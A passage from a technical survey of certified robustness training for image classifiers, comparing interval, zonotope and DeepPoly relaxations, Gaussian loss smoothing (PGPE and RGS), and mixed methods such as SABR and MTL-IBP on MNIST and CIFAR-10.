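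The same researchers then took the dense MNIST network after ordinary training, shifted its first-layer weights along the gradient, and recorded the lower bound of one output at ε = 0.15. The hBox, DeepPoly and CROWN-IBP (R) bounds jumped, DeepPoly's most often, while the IBP and DeepZ bounds did not. Balauca and colleagues found a similar pattern on CNN3 after adversarial training, where the DeepPoly and CROWN-IBP losses were jagged along the DeepPoly gradient and the IBP loss was smooth.

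Networks trained with hBox or DeepPoly had far fewer jumps at the end of training, although they still certified fewer images than the IBP network. Jovanović and colleagues suggest that jumps earlier in training had already harmed these networks. To check, they measured the loss every 50 training steps at 500 points along a short line through the current weights. They counted a jump wherever the loss changed over ten times as much between two neighbouring points as it did on either side. With hBox, many inputs showed jumps early on and fewer later, as the ReLUs became stable. With DeepPoly, more ReLUs stayed unstable and the jumps continued. These results are consistent with the suggestion, but don't show that the early jumps caused the low final accuracy.

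The evidence on sensitivity during training is weaker because it comes from a formula rather than the shape of the loss. For each batch, the program counted the layers with at least one unstable ReLU and put that number into the degree formula. A layer with one unstable neuron therefore counts as much as a layer with 400. DeepZ scores high very early by this method, but the score would be the same whether the loss was nearly linear or highly irregular.

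### Five relaxations and two properties

The IBP loss has neither jumps nor a high degree. The hBox loss has only jumps, the DeepZ loss has only a high degree, and the DeepPoly and CROWN-IBP (R) losses have both. IBP usually trains the best networks, as the explanation predicts.

Five relaxations are too few to support a causal claim on their own. IBP needs the least computation of the five and is the only one that ignores dependence between neurons in every layer, and either fact would explain its lead as well as the two properties do. The two properties also explain little of the order of the other four. CROWN-IBP (R) has both defects, yet it beats DeepZ, which has one, in all six of the main comparisons at large radii. Jovanović and colleagues point out that the degree for DeepZ is higher than for CROWN-IBP (R), which would explain this result, but they offer that finer measure as a possible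 extension of their two-way classification.

The results also change with the radius, although the classification does not. DeepZ certified more images than IBP on the dense MNIST network at radii 0.1 and 0.2, but far fewer at 0.3. This might be because both defects arise only at unstable ReLUs, which become more numerous as the radius grows. Nobody has tested this explanation directly in these experiments. Deliberately changing one relaxation gives better evidence.

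### Intervals with added jumps

Jovanović and colleagues added jumps to the loosened IBP of their earlier experiment, which widens each interval by a constant ω at both ends. In the version with jumps, the extra width at each end follows a sawtooth, climbing from 0 to ω and dropping back to 0. A setting F gives the number of drops for each unit that the bound moves. Because the extra width never exceeds ω, the version with jumps is tighter than the continuous one on any fixed network. These are the certified accuracies in percent for the convolutional MNIST network at ε = 0.3, over four seeds:

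| Version | ω = 0.5 | ω = 1 | ω = 2 | ω = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 82.0 ± 0.6 | 80.0 ± 0.6 | 73.4 ± 2.0 | 45.4 ± 12.2 |
| F = 1 | 83.1 ± 0.4 | 81.8 ± 0.4 | 78.3 ± 0.8 | 73.8 ± 0.6 |
| F = 10 | 82.5 ± 0.7 | 80.8 ± 0.5 | 75.6 ± 1.3 | 32.7 ± 22.1 |
| F = 100 | 82.0 ± 0.5 | 79.9 ± 0.5 | 68.0 ± 2.5 | 20.1 ± 15.2 |
| F = 300 | 82.3 ± 0.2 | 79.0 ± 0.2 | 24.9 ± 13.8 | 11.3 ± 0.0 |
| F = 1,000 | 81.9 ± 0.3 | 57.0 ± 12.9 | 11.3 ± 0.0 | 11.3 ± 0.0 |

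With few jumps, the tighter version does better, by 5 points at ω = 2. With many large jumps, accuracy falls to 11.3%, no better than giving every image the same label. Within each column, the rows with jumps have about the same average looseness, so the fall from 81.8% to 57.0% at ω = 1 is good evidence that jumps can severely harm training. But at ω = 0.5, even 1,000 jumps per unit lower accuracy by only about a point.

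The sawtooth also changes the gradients. Between drops, the widened bound changes 1 + ωF times as fast as the original, or 1,001 times as fast for ω = 1 and F = 1,000. The drops cancel this extra change over longer distances, but the gradient doesn't reflect them. Jumps in hBox and DeepPoly don't come with such steep slopes, so the collapse may overstate the harm their jumps do.

### Repairing the tighter relaxations

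In the opposite experiment, which removes the defects, Jovanović and colleagues combined different upper and lower lines for active, inactive and unstable ReLUs. They discarded the unsound and clearly inferior combinations and added some variants with gradual switching or with hidden-layer bounds from IBP, which gave 19 modified relaxations. The table compares the most informative of these with the originals by certified accuracy (in percent) on MNIST at ε = 0.3.

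| Relaxation | Change | Dense | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | none | 74.0 | 86.8 |
| DeepZ | none | 64.2 | 69.8 |
| DeepZ | slope always 0 | 45.4 | 69.0 |
| DeepZ | slope always 1 | 30.4 | 61.0 |
| DeepZ | hidden-layer l and u from IBP | 72.1 | 76.7 |
| DeepPoly | none | 57.3 | 70.2 |
| DeepPoly | gradual switch between lower bounds | 65.5 | 73.0 |
| DeepPoly | gradual switch, hidden-layer l and u from IBP | 72.0 | 79.6 |
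| DeepPoly | lower bound always 0 | 44.6 | 82.6 |
| DeepPoly | lower bound always 0, active ReLUs loosened to remove jumps | 72.4 | 85.2 |

Several rows support the explanation. Replacing DeepPoly's sudden switch with a gradual one adds 8 points on the dense network and 3 on the convolutional one. Taking l and u from IBP lowers the degree for DeepZ and adds 7 to 8 points, even though it loosens the bounds. Fixing the DeepZ slope also lowers the degree, but it introduces jumps and loosens the bounds, and the results get worse.

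Other rows are harder to explain. DeepPoly with a lower bound of 0 for every unstable ReLU still has jumps and a high degree, but it gains 12 points on one network and loses 13 on the other. Removing the remaining jumps brings it within 2 points of IBP on both. This version still uses the chord with slope u/(u − l), so its degree under the formula is as high as DeepPoly's. Evidently, a high degree doesn't always prevent good training.

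Tightness also matters. Four of the modifications have neither jumps nor a high degree, but they lost most or all of their tightness and certified less than 19% on both networks. Eight of the 19 modifications certified less than 20% on both.

None of the 19 modifications beat IBP in the published comparison. This result is fairly solid on the convolutional network, where IBP averaged 86.1% over ten seeds and the best modification reached 85.2%. On the dense network, the three best modifications reached 72.0 to 72.4%, above IBP's ten-seed average of 70.7%, but each modification was run only once, so the order there is uncertain.

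### Smoothness and the size of gradient changes

A year before the study by Jovanović and colleagues appeared in its final form, another group had reached a similar conclusion from the gradients themselves. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with IBP, CROWN-IBP (R) and CAP, which gives the DeepZ bounds. They tracked three quantities while ε rose:

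- how much the loss varies along the gradient direction, up to five times the length of the actual step
- the distance between the gradients before and after a step
- the cosine distance between those gradients, which is 0 if they point the same way and 2 if they are opposite

Early in training, while ε was small, the tighter methods had lower training losses: 0.85 for CAP, 1.20 for CROWN-IBP (R) and 1.64 for IBP. But the IBP loss varied little throughout, while the CAP gradients were unstable early in the rise of ε and the CROWN-IBP (R) gradients were unstable midway through it. By the time ε reached its full value, IBP had a lower loss than both. Lee and colleagues conclude that tight bounds give training a good start at small radii, but that the weights then settle at values suited to those radii and cannot move far enough when ε grows.

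Their theory links these measurements to progress in training. For a suitable step size, one step reduces the loss at the full radius to at most

(1 − (μ/2) · cos²φ / ‖Hu‖) times its previous value.

Here μ is a constant that relates the gradient's length to the loss, and φ is the angle between the gradient at the current radius and the gradient at the full radius. ‖Hu‖ measures how quickly the gradient changes along the step, and the guaranteed reduction is small when ‖Hu‖ is large.

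A second theorem connects this change to the relaxation. Every method in the study bounds a logit difference by a linear function of the input, g·x + b, where g and b depend on the weights. The theorem bounds the change in the loss gradient by a sum of three terms. Two depend on how g changes with the weights, and the third is proportional to the step length. IBP always has g = 0, so only the third term remains.

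This is less of an advantage for IBP than it seems. When g = 0, b is the whole bound, and the theorem assumes that the gradient of b changes smoothly with the weights. The constant in the third term could therefore be large for IBP. The theorem also compares only upper limits, so a higher limit for CAP does not prove that its gradients change more.

Jovanović and colleagues object that the smoothness assumptions rule out hBox, DeepPoly and CROWN-IBP (R), because their bounds jump. The theory then cannot explain the results for three of the five relaxations. Strictly, the assumptions also fail for IBP and DeepZ at the kinks where a ReLU changes status, though they can hold between kinks. The objection does not affect the measurements, which do not depend on the theorem.

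Lee and colleagues also designed a relaxation to be both tight and smooth. It uses IBP for the hidden layers, as CROWN-IBP (R) does. In the final pass, it starts with a random lower slope between 0 and 1 for each unstable ReLU and adjusts all the slopes with one gradient step that tightens the bound. Most slopes end at 0, which makes g less sensitive to the weights. Setting every slope to 0 made the loss even smoother, but the bounds were looser and the network was worse. The table gives certified accuracy in percent, converted from their error rates. Each network is certified with the same bound used to train it. The CIFAR-10 results are for the smaller of their two networks.

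| Setting | IBP | CROWN-IBP (R) | CAP | Adjusted slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 96.5 | 97.9 | 96.8 | 97.6 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 89.6 | 83.7 | 52.2 | 90.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 44.6 | 49.9 | 51.5 | 50.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 37.2 | 35.5 | 38.1 | 38.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 6/255 | 31.2 | 29.0 | 31.0 | 33.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 29.1 | 24.6 | 27.0 | 30.3 |

The adjusted slopes beat IBP in every row, so a relaxation tighter than IBP in its final pass can train better networks even at large radii. Their lead is small at the largest radii, 0.6 points on MNIST and 1.2 on CIFAR-10. On the larger CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, the method certified 31.6%, against 29.1% for IBP. Zhang and colleagues had reported 33.1% for the version of CROWN-IBP that gradually switches to the IBP loss. Lee and colleagues attribute this higher figure to the smoother loss at the end of training.

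CAP's results also show that a rough loss need not lead to a less robust network. On CIFAR-10, CAP's certified accuracy was 7 points higher than IBP's at 2/255 and 2 points lower at 8/255. Both networks had the same accuracy under PGD at 8/255, 33.2%, so CAP's deficit there could come from its certifier rather than from failed optimisation. On MNIST at 0.3, a better certifier could not close the gap with IBP, because the CAP network's accuracy under PGD was 64.2%, compared with 94.2% for IBP.

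The adjusted slopes change both the tightness of the bound and the smoothness of the loss, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. A cleaner test would smooth the loss without changing the relaxation.

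## Experiments that smooth the training loss

Balauca and colleagues ran such a test by keeping each relaxation unchanged and averaging its loss over small random changes to the weights, a technique they call Gaussian loss smoothing. If jumps and sensitivity hold the tighter relaxations back, smoothing should help those relaxations and do little for IBP.

### Averaging over random weight changes

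The smoothed loss at weights θ is

L_σ(θ) = the average of L(θ + ε),

where every entry of ε is an independent normal random number with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The noise affects only training, and certification uses the final weights unchanged. The technique is separate from randomised smoothing, a certification method that adds noise to the inputs and gives probabilistic guarantees.

The main theorem covers any loss that grows more slowly than roughly exp(|θ|²). Bounds on ReLU networks grow only polynomially with the weights, so the losses in these experiments qualify. For such a loss, L_σ has no jumps or kinks and has derivatives of every order. If the weights stay in a bounded region, its slope also stays below a fixed limit. This works because the average is an integral of L against a Gaussian density centred at θ, so differentiation acts on the density instead of on L:

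gradient of L_σ(θ) = the average of L(θ + ε) · ε/σ².

The theorem also shows that smoothing reduces the sharpness of a local optimum, which is the largest change in loss within the surrounding region that contains no other local minimum. Poor local minima therefore become shallower.

The DeepPoly toy loss from the previous section, which is 1 for w ≤ 0 and w for w > 0, shows the effect on a jump. The slope of its smoothed version is

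Φ(w/σ) − φ(w/σ)/σ,

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is its cumulative distribution. With σ = 0.1, the slope at w = 0.05 is −2.83 instead of +1, so descent moves away from the jump. It settles at w = 0.17, where the original loss is 0.17.

Too much smoothing gives a poor solution. With σ = 1, the minimum of the smoothed loss moves to w = −0.30, where the original loss is 1. The theorem guarantees a smooth loss for every σ, but not that the original loss is low at its minima. Balauca and colleagues argue informally that narrow minima disappear first as σ grows while wide ones stay near their original positions, so a suitable σ is neither too small nor too large.

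They looked for that range on the small CNN3 network after adversarial training. At σ = 0.000001, the DeepPoly and CROWN-IBP (R) losses were still rough. At 0.00005, a poor local minimum in the DeepPoly loss vanished, and at 0.0005 the loss curves were almost flat. But training later worked best with σ between 0.001 and 0.01, where the loss would give almost no signal, judging by these curves. The curves are a poor guide to what smoothing did during training because they cover only a short stretch of weights, and a loss that looks flat there can still slope over longer distances.

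### PGPE: gradients from loss values alone

Computing the average exactly is infeasible, so Balauca and colleagues estimate its gradient in two ways. PGPE (policy gradients with parameter-based exploration) follows the formula above and uses no derivative of the loss:

1. Draw 128 random vectors εᵢ, each with one entry per weight.
2. Compute the robust loss on a batch of images at θ + εᵢ and at θ − εᵢ, which takes 256 evaluations.
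3. Average εᵢ · [L(θ + εᵢ) − L(θ − εᵢ)]/(2σ²) over the 128 pairs.
4. Use the result as the gradient for an ordinary descent step, adjust σ, and repeat.

In the toy example at w = 0.05, a draw of ε = 0.1 gives a loss of 0.15 at w + ε and a loss of 1 at w − ε. The gradient estimate from this pair is −4.25, and the average over many draws approaches the exact value, −2.83.

PGPE's weakness is that each estimate can only combine the directions it has sampled. CNN3 has about 5,200 weights on MNIST, so 128 directions cover a small part of the space, and training is slow. In one test with DeepPoly on MNIST, certified accuracy rose from 94.02% to 94.07% with 64 evaluations per step and to 94.50% with 1,024, while the compute used grew from 88 to 1,192 GPU-hours (hours on a single graphics card).

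### Results on a small network

In their main experiment, Balauca and colleagues trained CNN3 with PGPE on four relaxations and certified every network with the same branch-and-bound verifier. Each cell shows standard and certified accuracy in percent. The networks in the first and last rows were trained with ordinary gradients.

| Training | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
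|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (PGD) | 98.43 / 87.27 | 96.08 / 75.14 | 60.35 / 34.62 | 50.18 / 7.90 |
| IBP, PGPE | 94.52 / 87.02 | 89.16 / 74.00 | 44.55 / 34.09 | 30.48 / 21.75 |
| hBox, PGPE | 96.12 / 90.57 | 86.58 / 70.52 | – | – |
| CROWN-IBP (R), PGPE | 96.69 / 90.23 | 90.57 / 71.95 | 51.19 / 37.51 | 32.36 / 21.40 |
| DeepPoly, PGPE | 97.44 / 91.53 | 91.05 / 74.28 | 54.17 / 38.95 | 31.37 / 22.19 |
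| IBP, ordinary | 96.02 / 91.23 | 91.02 / 77.23 | 48.05 / 37.69 | 34.63 / 25.72 |

Under PGPE, DeepPoly beats IBP on both measures in all four settings, the reverse of their order under ordinary training. Its lead in certified accuracy is 4.5 to 4.9 points at the small radii. At the large radii it is only 0.3 and 0.4 points, which could easily be chance.

DeepPoly's lead is also due in large part to PGPE lowering IBP's certified accuracy by 3.2 to 4.2 points compared with ordinary training. The IBP loss is already continuous and easy to optimise, so smoothing helps little, and the drop is probably due to PGPE being a weak optimiser. Compared with ordinary IBP training, DeepPoly with PGPE is 0.3 points ahead on MNIST at radius 0.1 and 1.3 points ahead on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, but 3 to 3.5 points behind at the large radii.

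### The adversarially trained starting point

To save time, every PGPE run started from an adversarially trained network, whereas the ordinary runs started from an initialisation designed for IBP. The PGPE and ordinary runs therefore differ in their starting point as well as their gradient.

The table's first row roughly shows where PGPE began. At MNIST 0.1, DeepPoly training raised certified accuracy from 87.27% to 91.53%, while accuracy under attack barely changed, from 91.62% to 91.79%. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where certified accuracy rose from 34.62% to 38.95% and accuracy under attack from 40.12% to 40.20%. PGPE seems to have kept the robustness from adversarial training and made more of it provable. At MNIST 0.3, however, all four PGPE networks had lower certified accuracy than the adversarially trained one.

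This start probably favours DeepPoly, whose bounds are informative from the beginning. Mao, Müller and colleagues found that interval bounds on an adversarially trained network can be hundreds of times too wide. IBP training therefore has to change the weights a great deal before its bounds become useful. PGPE is badly suited to this because it explores only 128 directions at a time, and its runs at small radii also skipped the gradual increase in ε. Ordinary DeepPoly training from the same adversarially trained network would separate the effect of smoothing from that of the start.

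### hBox and α-CROWN

hBox is the only zonotope variant in these experiments, and it gained more from PGPE than any other relaxation. Its certified accuracy rose by 2.4 points at MNIST 0.1, from 88.18% to 90.57%, and by 12.7 points at 0.3, from 57.86% to 70.52%. The hBox loss has jumps but a low polynomial degree, so a large gain from smoothing is what the optimisation account predicts. The different starting point may explain much of the gain at 0.3, though, because the adversarially trained network already certified 75.14% there.

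Under PGPE, hBox beats IBP by 3.6 points at radius 0.1 but trails it by 3.5 points at radius 0.3. Because hBox is strictly tighter than IBP, a perfect optimiser would never do worse with it, so PGPE evidently still fails to find better weights for hBox at radius 0.3.

Because PGPE needs only loss values, it can also train on bounds without a usable derivative. Balauca and colleagues tried this with α-CROWN on CNN3-tiny. For each batch, they started every lower slope at 0.5 and took one step of size 0.5 to tighten the bound, so each slope ended at 0 or 1. They say this takes twice the computation of DeepPoly, but they recorded 5.86 GPU-hours per epoch, compared with 1.73 for DeepPoly. They suggest that PGPE could also train on multi-neuron relaxations or bounds from branch-and-bound. Given the computation required, such training would be limited to very small networks for now.

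PGPE's clearest success was in training CNN3-tiny with DeepPoly. On MNIST 0.1, it reached 85.00% certified accuracy, compared with 68.47% for ordinary DeepPoly training and 82.46% for ordinary IBP training. PGPE's sampled directions cover a larger share of the weights in such a small network, which probably helped.

### RGS: averaging ordinary gradients

Randomised gradient smoothing (RGS) needs far less computation. Each step works as follows:

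1. Draw two random changes to the weights, with σ = 0.001 at the start of training.
2. Compute the ordinary gradient of the robust loss at each of the two changed settings.
3. Average the two gradients and update the original weights.
4. Multiply σ by 0.4 whenever the learning rate falls.

Each gradient covers every weight, so RGS does not have PGPE's problem of too few directions. For CNN5 on MNIST, RGS takes one GPU-hour per epoch, while PGPE would take an estimated 40. On CIFAR-10, the figures are 2.2 GPU-hours for RGS and about 48 for PGPE.

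The theorem's guarantee no longer holds with this saving. The gradients on either side of a jump in the loss do not reflect the jump, so averaging them cannot recover it. In the toy example at w = 0.05, the two sampled points have gradients 1 and 0, and their average still points towards the jump. Over all draws with σ = 0.1, the average gradient is +0.69, although the smoothed loss has a slope of −2.83.

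Balauca and colleagues describe such a loss as the sum of a continuous part and a part made of flat steps. RGS minimises only the continuous part, which works if both parts have their minima in similar places. With many weights, some losses can't be split this way. Their counterexample is x₁ · sign(x₂), where the height of the jump depends on x₁. In such cases, the outcome depends on the path training takes.

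RGS still helps. These are certified accuracies for DeepPoly with ordinary gradients and with RGS:

| Network and setting | Ordinary (%) | RGS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CNN3-tiny, MNIST, 0.1 | 68.47 | 82.66 |
| CNN3, MNIST, 0.1 | 90.04 | 91.88 |
| CNN5, MNIST, 0.1 | 95.95 | 97.56 |
| CNN3, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 36.72 | 41.14 |
| CNN5, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 53.16 | 54.83 |

This comparison is cleaner than the one with PGPE. According to the final version of the paper, RGS used the same schedule, settings and kind of starting weights as ordinary training. An earlier version reports the same CNN3 and CNN5 results at MNIST 0.1 but describes shorter schedules. However, RGS computes two gradients for every update.

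IBP serves as a control. On CNN3 at MNIST 0.1, RGS lowered IBP's certified accuracy from 91.23% to 90.46%, but raised that of CROWN-IBP (R) from 88.76% to 90.71%. Random changes to the weights therefore don't improve certified training in general. They helped the two tighter relaxations, CROWN-IBP (R) and DeepPoly, and under RGS certified accuracy increased with tightness, from IBP to CROWN-IBP (R) to DeepPoly. This is probably the study's best evidence for the optimisation account, though it covers only one small network at one small radius.

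The success of RGS also weakens the part of that account that concerns jumps in the loss. On CNN3, RGS matches PGPE on MNIST at 0.1 and beats it by 2.2 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, even though only PGPE can detect jumps. Either jumps matter less than the general roughness of the DeepPoly loss, or PGPE's poor gradient estimates cancel out its advantage. Balauca and colleagues favour the second explanation, noting that PGPE beats RGS by 2.3 points on CNN3-tiny.

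### Larger networks at small radii

On CNN5, Balauca and colleagues compared RGS with SABR and with MTL-IBP, which mixes an attack loss with the IBP loss. Each cell shows standard and certified accuracy in percent.

| Training on CNN5 | MNIST, 0.1 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 97.94 / 95.82 | 54.92 / 45.36 |
| SABR | 98.81 / 96.28 | 66.73 / 52.11 |
| MTL-IBP | 98.74 / 96.25 | 67.03 / 53.81 |
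| DeepPoly | 98.50 / 95.95 | 65.43 / 53.16 |
| DeepPoly with RGS | 99.34 / 97.56 | 67.62 / 54.83 |

DeepPoly with RGS scores highest on both measures in both settings. On CIFAR-10, most of its lead over IBP in certified accuracy comes from the DeepPoly relaxation, which adds 7.8 points, while RGS adds another 1.7. On MNIST, most of the lead comes from RGS, which adds 1.6 points to the 0.1 gained from the relaxation alone.

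The lead over MTL-IBP grows with network width. CNN5-L has four times as many channels in each convolutional layer and about 1.3 million parameters. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, DeepPoly with RGS reached 59.34% certified accuracy on this network, compared with 56.36% for MTL-IBP, one of the strongest interval-based methods. With the same architecture, the tighter relaxation therefore produced the more certifiable network.

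MTL-IBP has the highest certified accuracy when the architecture is not fixed. It reached 63.24% on the larger CNN7, nearly 4 points more than DeepPoly with RGS on CNN5-L. De Palma later got almost the same result for MTL-IBP on CNN7, an average of 63.21% over four runs. Nobody has reported results for DeepPoly with RGS on CNN7, so it is unknown whether it would keep its lead over MTL-IBP there.

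Training time is the main obstacle. RGS takes 2.2 GPU-hours per epoch on CNN5, or about 350 GPU-hours for 160 epochs, compared with one hour for IBP and just over three for MTL-IBP on the same kind of card. On CNN5-L, RGS takes 4.4 GPU-hours per epoch on a faster card, or about 700 GPU-hours for a full run.

### Large radii

Smoothing did not rescue DeepPoly at large radii. The table shows standard and certified accuracy in percent on CNN5.

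| Training on CNN5 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 94.95 / 87.71 | 41.05 / 29.12 |
| MTL-IBP | 97.08 / 88.68 | 44.53 / 29.62 |
| DeepPoly with RGS | 95.79 / 87.04 | 40.10 / 25.25 |
| DeepPoly with RGS, from IBP weights | 95.47 / 88.69 | 41.66 / 29.25 |

From the usual starting point, DeepPoly with RGS has a certified accuracy 0.7 points lower than IBP's on MNIST and 3.9 points lower on CIFAR-10. Balauca and colleagues speculate that a large ε makes many more ReLUs unstable, which makes certification much harder, and that only IBP regularises the network strongly enough to compensate. Their attack results don't fit this explanation well. On CIFAR-10, the DeepPoly network's accuracy under attack is 25.93%, so a perfect verifier could raise its certified accuracy by at most 0.7 points. Harder certification therefore explains little of the 3.9-point gap, and the DeepPoly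 network is less robust than the IBP network.

DeepPoly with RGS gives better results when it starts from IBP-trained weights. It improves on the starting network's certified accuracy by 1.0 point on MNIST and 0.1 on CIFAR-10, and raises standard accuracy by about half a point on both. Its certified accuracy on MNIST matches that of MTL-IBP. But these networks had an extra round of training, and there was no control that continued IBP training instead, so the gains can't be attributed to the tighter relaxation. The large difference between the two DeepPoly runs on CIFAR-10 shows that good weights for DeepPoly exist near the IBP solution and that smoothed training from the usual initialization fails to find comparable ones.

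### Unequal tuning

Balauca and colleagues tuned the method-specific settings of SABR and MTL-IBP extensively, but could not do the same for PGPE. This makes the wins over SABR and MTL-IBP more credible, though further tuning might still change the smaller ones. Kaulen and colleagues searched jointly over learning rates, schedules, loss weights and the training radius on CNN7. For SABR on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, their settings improved both standard and certified accuracy by more than a point over the best earlier results. DeepPoly with RGS leads MTL-IBP by about the same amount on the ordinary CNN5, 1.0 point in certified accuracy. Its 3-point lead on CNN5-L is harder to attribute to tuning.

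Plain IBP may have more room to improve. Kaulen and colleagues found that it does better when training puts more weight on the ordinary loss, warms up for longer and increases ε more slowly than usual. Their search used 300 training runs for each method on each benchmark. The same search for DeepPoly with RGS on CNN5 would take over 100,000 GPU-hours, so an equally thorough comparison is unlikely soon.

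### Follow-up work and the missing DeepZ test

No one appears to have independently replicated the smoothing results. De Palma cites the study as an attempt to solve the optimisation problems of tight relaxations, but still builds on IBP. *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (2025) takes a different approach to a related problem. Its hybrid zonotopes, which are unrelated to hBox, restrict some noise variables to exactly −1 or 1. Checking whether such a set reaches an unsafe region requires solving a mixed-integer program, whose optimum may not change when the weights change slightly and so gives no useful gradient. The method therefore trains on a convex relaxation of that program, which gives informative gradients and an upper bound on the original loss. Between training steps, an exact check determines whether the network is already safe.

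DeepZ with Gaussian loss smoothing also seems to be untested, although it would be an unusually informative case. The DeepZ loss has no jumps, so any gain from smoothing would have to come from reducing its sensitivity, whereas the DeepPoly loss has both jumps and sensitivity. RGS would also be better justified for DeepZ. The DeepZ bounds have kinks, but their slopes stay bounded as long as the weights do, and for such a function the average of the gradients at randomly perturbed weights equals the gradient of the smoothed loss.

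## Benchmarks of methods that mix attacks with bounds

Smoothing makes tight bounds easier to train on, but most recent work does not use them in training. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) places IBP at the core of all recent state-of-the-art methods for certified training. The leading methods for ReLU networks train with a mix of interval bounds and adversarial attacks, and use tight bounds only afterwards, to verify the trained network.

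### Loose bounds in training, tight bounds in verification

Training needs a loss that gradient descent can follow, but verification doesn't, because it leaves the weights unchanged. Verification can also take far longer per image. Mao and colleagues first tried to verify each test image with IBP and CROWN-IBP, then ran the branch-and-bound verifier MN-BAB for up to 1,000 seconds on each image still undecided. Training for 160 epochs on CIFAR-10 processes 8 million images, so even one second per image would take three months.

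A strong verifier also changes what training has to achieve. For MTL-IBP, one of the mixed methods, Kaulen and colleagues list published results with and without branch-and-bound. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, fast bounds alone certify 51.35% of the images, and branch-and-bound raises this to 63.24%. At 8/255, it raises the share only from 34.64% to 35.44%. Training at 2/255 can therefore leave the fast bounds fairly loose and rely on the verifier, whereas training at 8/255 has to produce a network that fast bounds can already certify.

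### Making interval training stable

Early IBP training needed hundreds or thousands of epochs, including a long phase of slowly increasing ε. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) traced the long training to two problems and fixed both without changing the relaxation.

The first problem is that interval bounds explode in an untrained network. An affine layer multiplies interval widths by |W|, and with random weights that are symmetric around zero, a ReLU halves the average width. If each neuron has n inputs, one layer therefore multiplies the average width by

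(n/2) · E|w|,

where E|w| is the average absolute weight. Xavier initialisation, a common default, makes this factor ¼√n. An example network in the paper has layers with 27, 576, 576 and 43,264 inputs per neuron, which gives factors of 1.3, 6, 6 and 52. Together they widen the intervals more than 2,000-fold.

Shi and colleagues instead draw each weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation √(2π)/n. The average absolute weight is then 2/n and the factor is 1. This keeps the widths constant but does not make the bounds more precise relative to the outputs, because smaller weights also shrink the outputs. They acknowledge that the low output variance may harm the early epochs, when ε is small and training is close to ordinary.

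The second problem is that IBP training switches off too many neurons. A ReLU whose input is always negative outputs exactly zero, so its interval has no width. This tightens the bounds, but the neuron no longer helps with classification. Adding batch normalisation after every layer leaves more neurons active, because it rescales each layer's values to a stable mean and variance, which centres the intervals near zero.

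Two penalties act while ε rises. The first compares the average interval width Δᵢ in layer i with the input width Δ₀:

(1/(cm)) · Σ max(0, c − Δ₀/Δᵢ), summed over the m hidden layers.

The tolerance c is between 0 and 1. With c = 0.5, the first penalty applies to a layer only if its intervals are more than twice as wide as the input's. The second penalty has the same form and applies when active neurons contribute much more, or much less, than inactive ones to the mean or variance of a layer's interval centres. Both penalties gradually decrease to zero as ε reaches its final value.

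The table gives averages over five runs on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Each run trained a CNN7 for 160 epochs and certified it with intervals. The accuracies are converted from error rates.

| Training recipe | Standard (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IBP without batch normalisation | 42.9 | 30.6 |
| Batch normalisation after every layer | 46.2 | 33.0 |
| The same, with the new initialisation | 45.4 | 32.4 |
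| Batch normalisation and both penalties | 47.6 | 33.7 |
| All components | 48.3 | 34.4 |

Certified accuracy rises by almost 4 points with the same relaxation, and batch normalisation accounts for more than half of the gain. Several gaps between relaxations in earlier studies are smaller than this increase. The initialisation lowers accuracy on its own and helps only when combined with the penalties. A full run took about 2.6 hours on one graphics card, which Shi and colleagues say is 20 to 60 times less computation than earlier methods needed. Nearly all later interval-based methods use this training recipe.

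### How CROWN-IBP moves from tighter bounds to intervals

CROWN-IBP, the training method, deals with the poor bounds at the start in another way. Zhang and colleagues computed two bounds on each logit difference, one from IBP and one from the tighter CROWN-IBP relaxation, and mixed them:

dᵢ = β · dᵢ(CROWN-IBP) + (1 − β) · dᵢ(IBP).

In the schedule that Shi and colleagues describe, the tighter bound has weight β = 1 − ε/ε_max, where ε is the current radius and ε_max is the final radius. With a final radius of 8/255, β is 0.75 when ε reaches 2/255 and 0 when ε reaches 8/255. The rest of training uses intervals alone, which is about half of a 160-epoch run in which ε rises for 80 epochs. A result labelled CROWN-IBP may therefore come from a network that finished training on plain IBP.

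The mixture is a guaranteed upper bound because the average of two upper bounds is also an upper bound, but it is not always tighter than IBP. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2021) explains that CROWN can give looser bounds than IBP on an IBP-trained network because IBP training adapts the weights to constant lines. The final bound can then get worse when CROWN's usual rule picks x instead of 0 as the lower line for an unstable ReLU. If CROWN uses 0 as the lower line and the chord as the upper line, its bounds are at least as tight as IBP's on every network.

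Starting training with tighter bounds does not guarantee a better result either. Under the 160-epoch schedule with full batch normalisation, Shi and colleagues got 30.3% certified accuracy from CROWN-IBP and 33.0% from IBP without their other improvements. They used a faster variant of CROWN-IBP called loss fusion, which bounds the loss directly instead of bounding each logit difference, and they found that this variant usually needs a longer schedule.

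### SABR: intervals on a small box around an attack

SABR, which Müller and co-workers introduced in 2023, applies IBP to only a small part of the perturbation set. For each image, it works as follows:

1. Run PGD to find a damaging point x_adv in B(x, ε).
2. Choose a fraction λ and move x_adv to the nearest point x_c in the smaller box B(x, (1 − λ)ε).
3. Propagate the box B(x_c, λε) through the network with IBP and compute the robust cross-entropy loss from the result.

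The second step keeps the small box inside the original one. Suppose a pixel has value 100, ε is 2 and λ is 0.1. If the attack raises the pixel to 102, the second step moves the centre to 101.8, so the box covers 101.6 to 102. The small box is a tenth as wide as the full box in each dimension, so the intervals grow much less as they pass through the network. With λ = 1 the method is ordinary IBP, and with λ = 0 it is adversarial training.

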